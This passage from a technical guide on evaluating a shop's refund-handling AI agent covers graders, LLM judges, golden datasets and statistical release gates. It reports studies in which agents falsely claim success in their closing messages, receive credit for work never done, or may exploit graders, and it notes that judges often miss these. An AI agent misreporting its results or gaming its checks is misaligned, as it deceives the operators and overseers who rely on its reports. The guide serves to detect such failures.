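| Web (Lù and colleagues) | Benchmark rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| | GPT-4o judge | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Phone (Wang and colleagues) | Benchmark rules | 98.6 | 87.2 |
| | GPT-5-mini judge | 86.9 | 93.6 |
| Customer service (Im) | State check | 87 | 80 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini judge | 58 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol judge, no policy | 77 | 77 |

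In all three settings, the code-based grader made fewer false passes than the judges in the table. Most of the judges, though not GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer false fails. False passes are usually the more expensive error for a release gate on refunds, which favors the code-based grader. But many false fails waste developers' time and may lead them to ignore the gate.

### Unfounded claims of success

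Judges may pass so many failed runs because agents often say they have succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed the state check. In 616 of those failed runs, the agent claimed success in its last message, with phrases such as "has been processed".

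Advani then tested whether five judges could tell such runs from real successes. Advani measured this by *AUROC*, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

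A much simpler program did better. It used the frequencies of words and word pairs in the agent's closing message, and scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If staff could read 10% of the runs, the program's selection would include 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge's. Half of the program's flags would be false alarms. It also learned vocabulary specific to one business, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The shop would have to train the program on its own labelled conversations.

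The design of this test partly explains why the judges did so badly. It left out runs in which the agent admitted failing, which are probably easier to recognise. It also treated the state check's verdicts as correct, although people disagreed with about 18% of them in Im's study. Some of the claims counted as false may also have been true, because an agent that refunds 70 dollars instead of 80 and reports the amount accurately would still count as falsely claiming success.

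Judges can give credit for work the agent never did. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on 233 tasks and used a judge for 4,096 of the scores. A program flagged 182 positive scores with little evidence behind them, and a second judge from another company found 143 of them unsupported. In 86 of these cases, the agent had repeated itself until it ran out of room for more text. In 26, the judge had mistaken the answer in its own rubric for the agent's answer. In another 20, the agent had typed a tool call as ordinary text, so the software never ran it. The refund agent could make the same mistake by writing `issue_refund(order_id=1042, amount=80)` in its reply to the customer, and a judge might conclude that the shop had paid.

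The 143 cases are 3.5% of the judged scores, but this figure isn't comparable with the 40% false passes in Im's study, because Liu and colleagues audited only positive scores that the program flagged as suspicious. Their audit could not detect false fails and would have missed false passes that looked plausible. Another reason is that 124 of the 143 cases came from open-weight models running on a single graphics card with a short context limit. On 100 runs that experts also scored, the audit halved the average error from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

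### Why the studies point in different directions

Much of the difference comes from what the rules compare. Many of the web benchmarks' rules require exact text or a certain final page, so they reject correct answers in an unexpected form. τ²-bench compares database records, which vary less because, for example, an order either has an 80-dollar refund or doesn't. The shop should therefore trust its state check more than a search for certain words in the agent's reply.

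The tasks also differ in how fully the request defines success. A request for a phone agent to set an alarm for seven defines it completely. But when a customer asks for a refund, the correct response may be to refuse, and a judge can't determine that without the return policy. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 mini was just as lenient after Im gave it the policy.

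A grader's accuracy also depends on the share of runs that succeeded. A grader that passed every run would be about 57% accurate in Im's study but 95% accurate for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, so accuracy figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

Graders detect different faults, so their ranking depends on which faults are in the sample. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this with medical agents. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults, a majority vote of judges caught 87%, and a rule-based checker caught 71%. But the benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. The rule-based checker also examined 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had passed. In nine of them, it found that the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the test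 result that justified the decision. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it refused a late return without calling `lookup_order`.

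## Building and maintaining the golden dataset

State checks and tool-call checks need an expected result for every task. If that result is wrong, the check will reject correct runs and accept faulty ones, even if its code has no bugs. The team has to get the expected results right at the start and update them whenever the policy or the tools change.

### Where tasks come from

Anthropic advises starting with the checks developers already do by hand before a release, then adding failures from the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with those that affect users most. Support tickets also preserve customers' own wording. But few customers complain about a refund they weren't owed, so the shop has to search its records for those. Experienced staff can write tasks for rare and expensive cases, such as a request for a refund on someone else's order.

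LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a similar mix of sources in *How we build evals for Deep Agents*: failures from staff's daily use, adapted public benchmarks and handwritten tests. The company groups tasks by the ability they test, because a label such as "external benchmark" wouldn't show which ability had declined. It also warns against adding hundreds of tests indiscriminately. Developers tend to adjust the agent until a test passes, so each test shifts the agent's behaviour towards what that test measures.

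A company with many recorded conversations can extract tasks from them. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, started with about 350,000 support transcripts. A model listed the steps that staff had taken, and a clustering program helped group them into 858 workflows. Automatic checks cut these to 130, and experts then cut them to 80. A model wrote 1,800 scenarios, and the researchers kept 500 in which GPT-5.5 could complete the conversation. That filter removes broken scenarios, but probably also some that were just too hard for GPT-5.5. Extracted workflows can also include bad habits, such as refunding late returns to end an argument, so someone has to notice the steps that break company policy.

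A new agent has no transcripts, so some teams generate tasks from the tool descriptions, as Karumuri and colleagues did. Their records contain a request, the expected calls, invented tool outputs and sometimes a longer conversation. For the refund agent, the generator would also need the return policy to determine which customers are owed a refund.

### How well synthetic tasks match real use

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared synthetic and real questions for a university chatbot that searches official documents. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8, and one student wrote only "Timetable?" Every generated question had an answer in the documents, but 49% of the students' questions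 were too ambiguous to match to one document or needed live or personal information.

The synthetic questions would have led the university to choose a slower search method for no benefit. With keyword matching, the search found the right page in its top five results for 90% of the synthetic questions, compared with 85% without it. For the students' questions, the figures were 53% with keyword matching and 55% without, a difference of only three questions. The search also took 1.7 times as long with keyword matching.

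Two earlier studies also found that synthetic questions can give misleading results. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), search systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and test sets made with GPT-4 favored systems based on GPT-4. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), five language models ranked differently on synthetic and human-written questions, sometimes in nearly opposite orders. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

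All three studies tested systems that search documents, so the gap could be larger or smaller for an agent that issues refunds. The shop could generate variations on rare cases, but use real tickets to decide how long and clear the messages should be and how often each type of request should appear.

### A complete task record

The record below is for the late return.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
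| Name and version | late-return-017, version 3 |
| Source | Support ticket, with the customer's details replaced |
| Slice | Refusals, return window closed |
| Severity | Critical, because a failure can pay out money the shop doesn't owe |
| Policy version | January 2026 (30 days) |
| Input | First message: "The jacket doesn't suit me, can I get my money back?" The simulated customer gives order number 1042 when asked, reports no defect and accepts a refusal |
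| Starting state | Test date 1 March 2026. Order 1042 is an 80-dollar jacket, delivered 19 January 2026 and not refunded |
| Allowed outcomes | No change to any record |
| Required actions | `lookup_order` and `check_eligibility` for order 1042 |
| Forbidden actions | Any call to `issue_refund` or `escalate` |
| Reply | Must meet the late-return rubric, version 2 |
| Paired task | late-return-018, the same request with delivery on 9 February 2026, where the shop owes the refund |
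| Reference solution | A stored run that passes every grader |
| Changes | Version 2 fixed the test date. Version 3 told the customer to accept a refusal |

Some tasks have more than one allowed outcome. For example, if the policy lets customers with a faulty item choose between a refund and a replacement, the record should list both unless the script specifies the customer's choice. Recording the policy version helps the team find the tasks that a new policy affects.

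### How many tasks to start with

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on because changes to a new agent often have large effects. For example, 30 tasks are enough to show a clear improvement if the refund agent passes 12 of them before the team adds the return policy to its prompt and 24 afterward.

Later changes have smaller effects, so the team needs many more trials to detect them. If a new prompt lowers the agent's success rate from 97% to 95%, the expected number of failures on 30 tasks rises from 0.9 to 1.5, which is too small a difference to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the same 30 tasks would measure the agent's performance on them more precisely, but not its performance on requests they don't cover.

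New tasks are most useful at a difficulty where the agent sometimes fails. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the expanded suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Likewise, if a refund agent already handles every plain late return, the shop would learn little from testing it on 50 more.

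### How faulty tasks and graders distort scores

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by one of the benchmark's developers, reports that replacing the original agent harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the tasks and grades raised it to 95%. These corrections therefore accounted for about a third of the total increase.

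The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and calculated a range of acceptable answers from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding errors. Some other tasks had unclear instructions. In all, the developers changed the grades on eight tasks and removed a ninth, which needed data from a web address that no longer worked.

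These faults were much less obvious when the best agents scored around 20%. After an Anthropic researcher pointed out several of them, the developers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand. Its 95% score therefore isn't directly comparable with older scores from models whose answers nobody rechecked.

A faulty grader can also reward an agent for ignoring instructions. Anthropic reports that the instructions in several METR tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated target. The refund suite would have a similar fault if the policy accepted returns on day 30 but the expected result for that day was a refusal.

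Faults in benchmark tasks are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those about agents and tool use. Some of these were false alarms, as people who reviewed 56 of the major faults fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix.

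In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine benchmarks that, like the refund suite, require applying written rules to individual cases. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting it raised three models' acceptance rates by more than 80 percentage points each, with no change to their answers. In a tax benchmark, the program that calculated the expected answers ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Fixing the program changed 27 of 300 expected answers. Another grader passed wrong answers because it checked whether an agent had reported the right total cost, but not whether the agent had correctly said that the budget was sufficient.

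Unclear policies can distort comparisons between models. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of trials on the seven ambiguous airline tasks and 65% on the other 43. The two other models' success rates were only about five points lower on the ambiguous tasks. Removing those tasks raised GPT-5's overall score by 4.5 points and the others' by less than one. Seven tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but a model can lose points on an ambiguous task for a defensible reading of the policy.

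The paper recommends checking each clause of a policy before writing any expected results. For the shop, this might raise four questions:

- Does the policy cover gifts?
- Does day 30 count as inside the window?
- If a customer exchanges an item, does the window restart?
- Does "delivered" include a parcel left with a neighbour?

### Checking tasks and reading transcripts

Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution* for each task, a known correct run that passes all the graders. This proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct run, but not that they reject faulty ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) also tests graders on faulty runs, such as one that does nothing or one that omits the last database change. It then deletes individual checks from the grader to see whether any run reveals that a check is missing.

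For the late return, the shop could write three faulty runs. In the first, the agent refuses politely but issues the refund, which should fail the state check. In the second, it refuses without looking up the order, which should fail the tool-call check. In the third, it makes the right calls but promises a refund, which the judge should catch.

This method can't find an error that the reference solution and the grader share. Xiao and Cai describe a tax program that counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, so the two errors cancelled and the total was right. A person should therefore work out the expected result from the policy independently. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of 580 generated conversation tasks, used both replayed reference solutions and a manual review of every task. The review found 101 tasks that needed correction.

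Reviewers should check the slice and severity as well as the expected result. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, five people read 1,000 generated transcripts and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but they corrected 165 of the finer labels, such as the type of failure. If someone put the late-return case in a slice for minor wording problems, an agent might pass the release gate despite issuing a forbidden refund.

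Once the agent has run, the team should read transcripts from many trials. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first sorts runs marked as failed into real agent failures, correct runs that the grader rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. It then looks for the cause of the agent's failures, so that nobody tries to fix an agent because of a faulty test. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for data-engineering agents, reviewers agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa of 0.85 on 50 sampled cases).

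The team also needs to read some successful runs, because correcting grading errors only in failed runs raises the score. For its time-horizon measurements, METR uses LLMs, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the grader. Several people then review the flagged runs.

### Keeping the dataset current

A dataset is *saturated* when the agent passes every solvable task. It can still reveal regressions but can't measure improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As the refund agent's tasks move to the regression suite, the shop needs to write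 harder ones for the capability suite.

A score that stays just below 100% may mean that some tasks are broken. If three of 100 tasks have wrong expected results, a perfect agent will score 97%. METR says it doesn't report time horizons at a 99% success rate partly because they would be sensitive to broken tasks.

A policy change can make a task's expected result wrong. If the shop extends the return window to 45 days, the team should update the expected result of late-return-017 and add a task with an order delivered 46 days ago. Without the new task, the suite could lose most of its late returns and stop testing whether the agent refuses them.

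The type of correction determines whether the team has to run the agent again. Xiao and Cai rescore stored answers when they correct only a grader or an expected result, but collect new answers when they change what the model sees. The 45-day window also changes the agent's instructions, so the team needs new transcripts. If the team corrects only a wrong amount in a state check, it can regrade the saved outcomes.

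Scores from different versions of a dataset are hard to compare. METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and updated 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Random variation and new evaluation software also contributed to these changes, but METR attributes only a small part to the software. After changing its dataset, the shop should run the old agent on the new version before comparing it with the new agent.

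Tasks can also leak into the agent. A developer fixing a failure might paste the test conversation into the prompt as an example, and the agent could then pass that task without getting better at similar ones. Published tasks may end up in a model's training data. METR requires the companies that host open models not to retain any data from its private tasks.

Even without direct copying, repeated adjustments can overfit an agent to its tests. A held-out set, like the one for calibrating the judge, helps detect this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues split their tasks into three groups when improving the system that writes their graders. They ran each proposed change on the first two groups, kept it only if results improved on the second, and held back the third. A program rejected changes that named a particular task or benchmark. They kept changes from only four of 32 rounds. CORE-Bench's developers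 also held back a private set of papers until an agent scored above 80% on the public ones.

The shop could hold out a quarter of its tasks and run them only on release candidates. The 41-day return and its 20-day pair should stay on the same side of the split. If developers read a held-out task's transcript to fix a failure, they can replace that task with a new one from a recent support ticket.

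## Setting regression thresholds

Suppose the shop's golden dataset has 50 ordinary tasks. The current refund agent passes 45 of them, and a version with a new prompt passes 43. The team should set its rules for blocking a release before it sees that result, because afterwards it is easy to explain away the two extra failures.

### Floors, limits on a fall and critical cases

An *absolute floor* is a minimum score, such as 85%. An agent could drop from 99% to 86% and still pass. A *maximum drop* limits how far the new version can score below a baseline, usually the version in production. It catches that decline, but an agent that was bad to begin with can still pass. It can also miss a gradual decline, since an agent that loses one point in each of ten releases never breaks a two-point limit. The team can catch this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older release.

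A *critical-case rule* blocks a release if the agent fails any case on a list of critical cases, whatever its average score. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. Song's release-gate template requires the agent to pass safety rules in every repeated trial and sets a 95% target for quality. Song proposes these thresholds and illustrates them with constructed examples, but doesn't test them on a real agent.

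A few clean trials on a critical case don't show that failures are rare. If the agent makes no forbidden refund in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of forbidden refunds is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. After five, which is too few for that approximation, the limit is 45%.

### Why a two-point limit on 50 tasks is mostly noise

If an agent passes each of *n* tasks with probability *p*, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 90% and *n* = 50, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, and a single task changes the score by 2 points.

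Suppose the shop blocks any version that scores more than 2 percentage points below the baseline of 45 out of 50 tasks, meaning any that passes 43 or fewer. This rule would block an unchanged agent with a 90% chance of passing each task 23% of the time, and an agent that is 2 points worse 39% of the time. If the baseline also comes from a single run of an agent at 90%, the rule would block an unchanged agent 31% of the time.

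*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a gate of this kind by planting faults in a system that handles support tickets, using 60 samples per dataset. Removing key safety constraints lowered the share of outputs that followed policy by 97 points on customer-service tickets and 93 on IT tickets, so almost any threshold would have caught it. A subtler fault on the IT tickets lowered routing accuracy by 1 point and policy compliance by 2, and the gate blocked that version too. Blocking it was correct because the fault was real, but 2 points on 60 samples is about one ticket, which an unchanged system could easily lose by chance.

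### Comparing the same tasks before and after

A *paired test* uses the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. Suppose another candidate gives these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 40 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 3 |

The score has fallen from 45 to 42 out of 50, or 6 percentage points. The 43 tasks on which the versions agree don't show which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the other seven. If the versions were equally good, each of the seven would be as likely to be a new failure as a new pass. The chance of five or more new failures would then be (21 + 7 + 1)/128, or 23%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided *p*-value of 0.45.

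That result is evidence of neither a regression nor safety. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 4-point gain to a 16-point loss. With five new failures and no new passes, the one-sided *p*-value would have been 0.03.

Small paired samples can reliably detect only large drops in performance. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand work to one another, calculates that 144 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points, assuming a strict significance level and two versions that disagree on 20% to 25% of tasks. A comparison with 48 pairs had enough statistical power to detect only differences of at least 30 points.

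### How many trials a gate needs

The team has to choose the size of drop it wants to detect, the rate of false blocks it will accept, and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a drop of that size. Suppose it wants a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, and will accept a 5% chance of blocking an agent that is still at 90%. It uses a one-sided test because it cares only about drops.

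If the baseline is a fixed number, such as a promised success rate of 90%, the number of trials is

*n* = (1.645 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 1.282 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)))² / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% rate of false blocks and 90% power. The result is about 100 trials, so the team would run 100 and block the release if 16 or more failed.

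Usually the baseline is itself a measured score, so it has its own error. The first square root then becomes √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)), where *p̄* is the average of the two rates, and the second becomes √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)). That gives about 217 trials of each version. Smaller falls need far more:

| Fall to detect | Trials against a fixed baseline | Trials per version if both are sampled |
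|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 102 | 217 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 748 |
| 90% to 88% | 2,070 | 4,191 |

Bjarnason and colleagues' results lead to a similar number for coding agents. Their agents' scores on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes about nine full runs, or 4,500 trials, for each agent.

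Most teams won't pay for thousands of simulated conversations per release. They can accept a release gate that catches only large drops in the average score, and use exact tests and critical cases for the faults they must not miss.

### Repeated trials and many slices

These calculations assume independent trials. Four trials of each of 50 tasks give less information than one trial of each of 200 tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If *m* is the number of trials per task and *ρ* is the correlation between trials of the same task, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the average score and its variation between runs imply a *ρ* of about 0.5. At that value, 200 trials on 50 tasks are equivalent to about 80 independent trials.

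Repeated trials are more useful if the team only wants to know whether the agent got worse on these 50 tasks. Either way, the team should calculate each task's change in pass rate, then test the 50 changes. Treating all 200 trials as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. A threshold set for the share of successful trials doesn't apply to pass^k.

Testing many slices makes false alarms more likely. If the shop tests 20 independent slices of an unchanged agent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Gates that require an exact result on each slice avoid this problem when the code being tested is deterministic.

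The *Holm correction* limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. The team sorts the 20 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/20, the second with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough. At the strictest level, 0.25%, the shop would need about 184 trials instead of 100 to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in a single slice against a fixed baseline. It is often more practical to let one test of the whole suite block the release and use falls in single slices to decide which transcripts to read.

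### Three verdicts and early stopping

A small sample often can't show whether an agent meets the threshold, but a pass/fail gate must still return one of those two verdicts. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression tests of agents, adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*. The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the floor, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the floor is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. With 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 100 trials, but with 200 the agent passes.

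AgentAssay saves trials by using the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test keeps a running total of the evidence and stops as soon as the total crosses a boundary. Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable, 80% is not, and the error rates are the same as before. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, because failures are twice as likely at the 80% rate. Each success subtracts 0.12. The test blocks the agent when the total reaches 2.89 and passes it at −2.25, so it would block an agent that began with five straight failures and pass one that began with 20 straight successes.

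By Wald's formulas, this takes about 54 trials on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the fixed number. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the same settings, but the second figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. Its formula for fixed samples also gives about 190 trials, where the text has 109.)

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, support and coding scenarios, at a cost of $227. He reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%, from a fixed 100 to 22. Every agent in the experiment passed every trial, so the sequential test always stopped at the same point. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials, and the saving would be closer to half.

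The experiment also can't show that the shorter test is as good at catching regressions, because Bhardwaj planted no faults for it to catch. Both the fixed test and the sequential one had a measured power of zero. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they probably resembled single replies more than whole refund conversations.

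Two stronger claims don't hold up well. AgentAssay can also summarise each transcript as a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its output was. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints had 86% power where pass-or-fail tests had none. Without a known change to detect, however, we can't tell real detections from false alarms. A changed fingerprint may also be harmless, as when the refund agent writes shorter replies. The second claim is a 100% saving from analysing stored transcripts instead of running the agent. Stored transcripts can reveal old violations but, as the paper acknowledges, they can't show whether a new version has regressed, because that version hasn't produced any transcripts yet.

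AgentAssay's regression rule fails a version only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the team cares about. If that size is 10 points and the agent is truly 10 points worse, the observed fall will be smaller than 10 points about half the time. The rule therefore has a power of about 50%, not the 90% stated in the paper's theorem. The team can avoid this by removing the size condition.

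Sequential testing is sound if the team follows its rules. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that Wald's test needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, and describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the team stops. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals may lose their validity if the evaluator keeps checking them and uses the results to decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that changes to the model during the test can invalidate the decision, and that the tasks must come in random order. If the shop ran its 20 easiest delivery questions first, the test could pass the agent before the agent had handled any late returns.

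### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

So far, the calculations have assumed that the grader is right. If a judge grades the replies, the share it flags mixes real faults with false alarms and leaves out the faults it missed. The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening tests. If *f* is the share of runs the judge flags, *r* is its recall of faults and *a* is its false-alarm rate (1 minus its specificity), the estimated true failure rate is

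*d* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

The judge that the shop calibrated earlier has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If it flags 100 of 1,000 new transcripts, the 10% flag rate is 8 points above the false-alarm rate. Because the judge misses most faults, this excess understates the share of faulty transcripts. Dividing it by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate gives an estimate of 0.08/0.38, or 21%. This matches the observed count, since 210 faulty transcripts would produce 84 correct flags and the 790 good ones about 16 false alarms, for a total of 100.

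The corrected failure rate is very sensitive to recall, which the shop estimated from only ten faulty transcripts. The confidence interval for recall ran from 17% to 69%. The corrected failure rate would be 53% if recall were 17%, and 12% if it were 69%.

The same scaling applies when comparing two versions of the agent. If the judge flags 10% of the old version's replies and 12% of the new version's, the estimated increase in the fault rate is 0.02/0.38, or about 5 percentage points. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both versions. If the new prompt causes a kind of false promise that the judge tends to miss, the flag rate could fall while the agent gets worse.

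When a judge flags nothing (*f* = 0), the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human review found 23 defects. If the gate's true recall and false-alarm rate are both zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and the gate would have flagged nothing whether 1% or 50% of the conversations were faulty. The absence of flags is informative only if the team has separately shown that the judge catches such faults. With a known recall of 40%, no flags in 100 runs would put an upper limit of roughly 7% on the failure rate.

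A gate with low recall can miss most failures even when it flags some. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate with a recall of about 20% flags 10% of runs, the true failure rate is between 29% and 56%. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they assumed a value for specificity, and they measured recall on recurring fault patterns rather than single turns.

### More precise estimates, and limits that allow for judge error

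*Prediction-powered inference* is often more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose staff label 100 randomly chosen transcripts from the new version and find 20 faulty, while the judge flags 9 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 11 points too low, so the team adds 11 points to the judge's 10% rate on the remaining transcripts, for an estimated fault rate of 21%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less useful.

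*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference in large samples unless the judge is perfect. It also compares the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each dataset. The 90% confidence intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless. Those from PPI++ and two similar methods were 27 to 30 points wide. The judges in this test were weak, and the gap would be smaller with a good one.

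One practical advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the team can reuse an old calibration set if the judge's error rates haven't changed, even if the agent now fails more often. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the new version's transcripts. For a release gate, those labels seem worth collecting, since they also show whether the judge handles the new version's mistakes.

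A gate must either pass or fail the agent, so an estimate of its failure rate is not enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of runs the judge may flag. If the true rate must stay below *L*, the limit on flagged runs is *a* + (*r* − *a*)*L*. For a 5% limit and the shop's judge, this gives 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.05, or 3.9%. They then subtract a margin from this limit to allow for chance variation in the judged runs and uncertainty about *r* and *a*.

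This margin can make a judge useless if it was calibrated on too few transcripts. With 1,000 judged transcripts but only the 10 faulty and 90 good calibration transcripts, the limit falls from 3.9% to about 1%. Even a perfect agent would usually fail, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies. With 100 faulty and 900 good calibration transcripts, the limit would be 2.6%, which a very good agent could meet.

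Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when using the judge is better than testing the human labels alone. False alarms matter a great deal when failures are rare. If 3% of the shop's replies are truly faulty and the limit is 5%, a judge with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate does worse than the labels alone, but one with the same recall and a 1% false alarm rate does better. Their method relies on approximations that become unreliable when the calibration set is tiny or failures are very rare, so it suits checks of tone and explanations better than checks for forbidden refunds.

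### A written gate for the refund agent

By now, suppose the shop has 220 ordinary tasks and 30 critical ones. Its gate could look like this, with any result between "pass" and "block" counting as inconclusive:

| Check | Runs | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Every exact test, once | All pass | Any fails |
| Critical tasks | 30 tasks, 10 trials each | No forbidden refund, duplicate refund or refund on the wrong order | Any of these |
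| Floor of 85% | 220 tasks, one trial each | 198 or more successes | 176 or fewer |
| Fall from production | Old version on the same 220 tasks | 95% interval for the fall stays below 10 points | One-sided McNemar *p* below 2.5% |
| Replies | Judge grades all 220, staff label a random 100 | 95% interval for the corrected failure rate is below 10% | Whole interval is above 10% |

The floor's numbers come from the same kind of interval that AgentAssay uses. The whole interval is above 85% at 198 successes and below 85% at 176. The test for a fall uses 2.5% instead of 5% because the gate allows a second look at the data, and two looks at 2.5% keep the total chance of a false block on this check within 5%. If a version meets both conditions in that row, the gate blocks it.

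Suppose the old version passes 206 tasks and the new one passes 202, with 12 new failures and eight new passes. The new version clears the floor. It also passes the comparison with the old version, since the one-sided *p*-value for the fall is 0.25 and the interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6. But if it refunds the 41-day-old jacket in one of the 300 critical trials, the gate blocks it. If `issue_refund` enforces the return window in code, the agent can only attempt the refund, and the shop has to decide in advance whether an attempt should also block the release. It seems reasonable to treat an attempt as an ordinary failure if an exact test covers the guardrail.

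The gate also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules, but excludes it from the quality score and reports it separately. In the shop's gate, a critical trial without a verdict would block the release until someone reads the transcript.

If the new version passes only 190 tasks, the floor check is inconclusive. The shop then takes these steps in order:

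1. **More trials.** The harness runs both versions on every task once more, and the team analyses the combined results by task. It does this only once.
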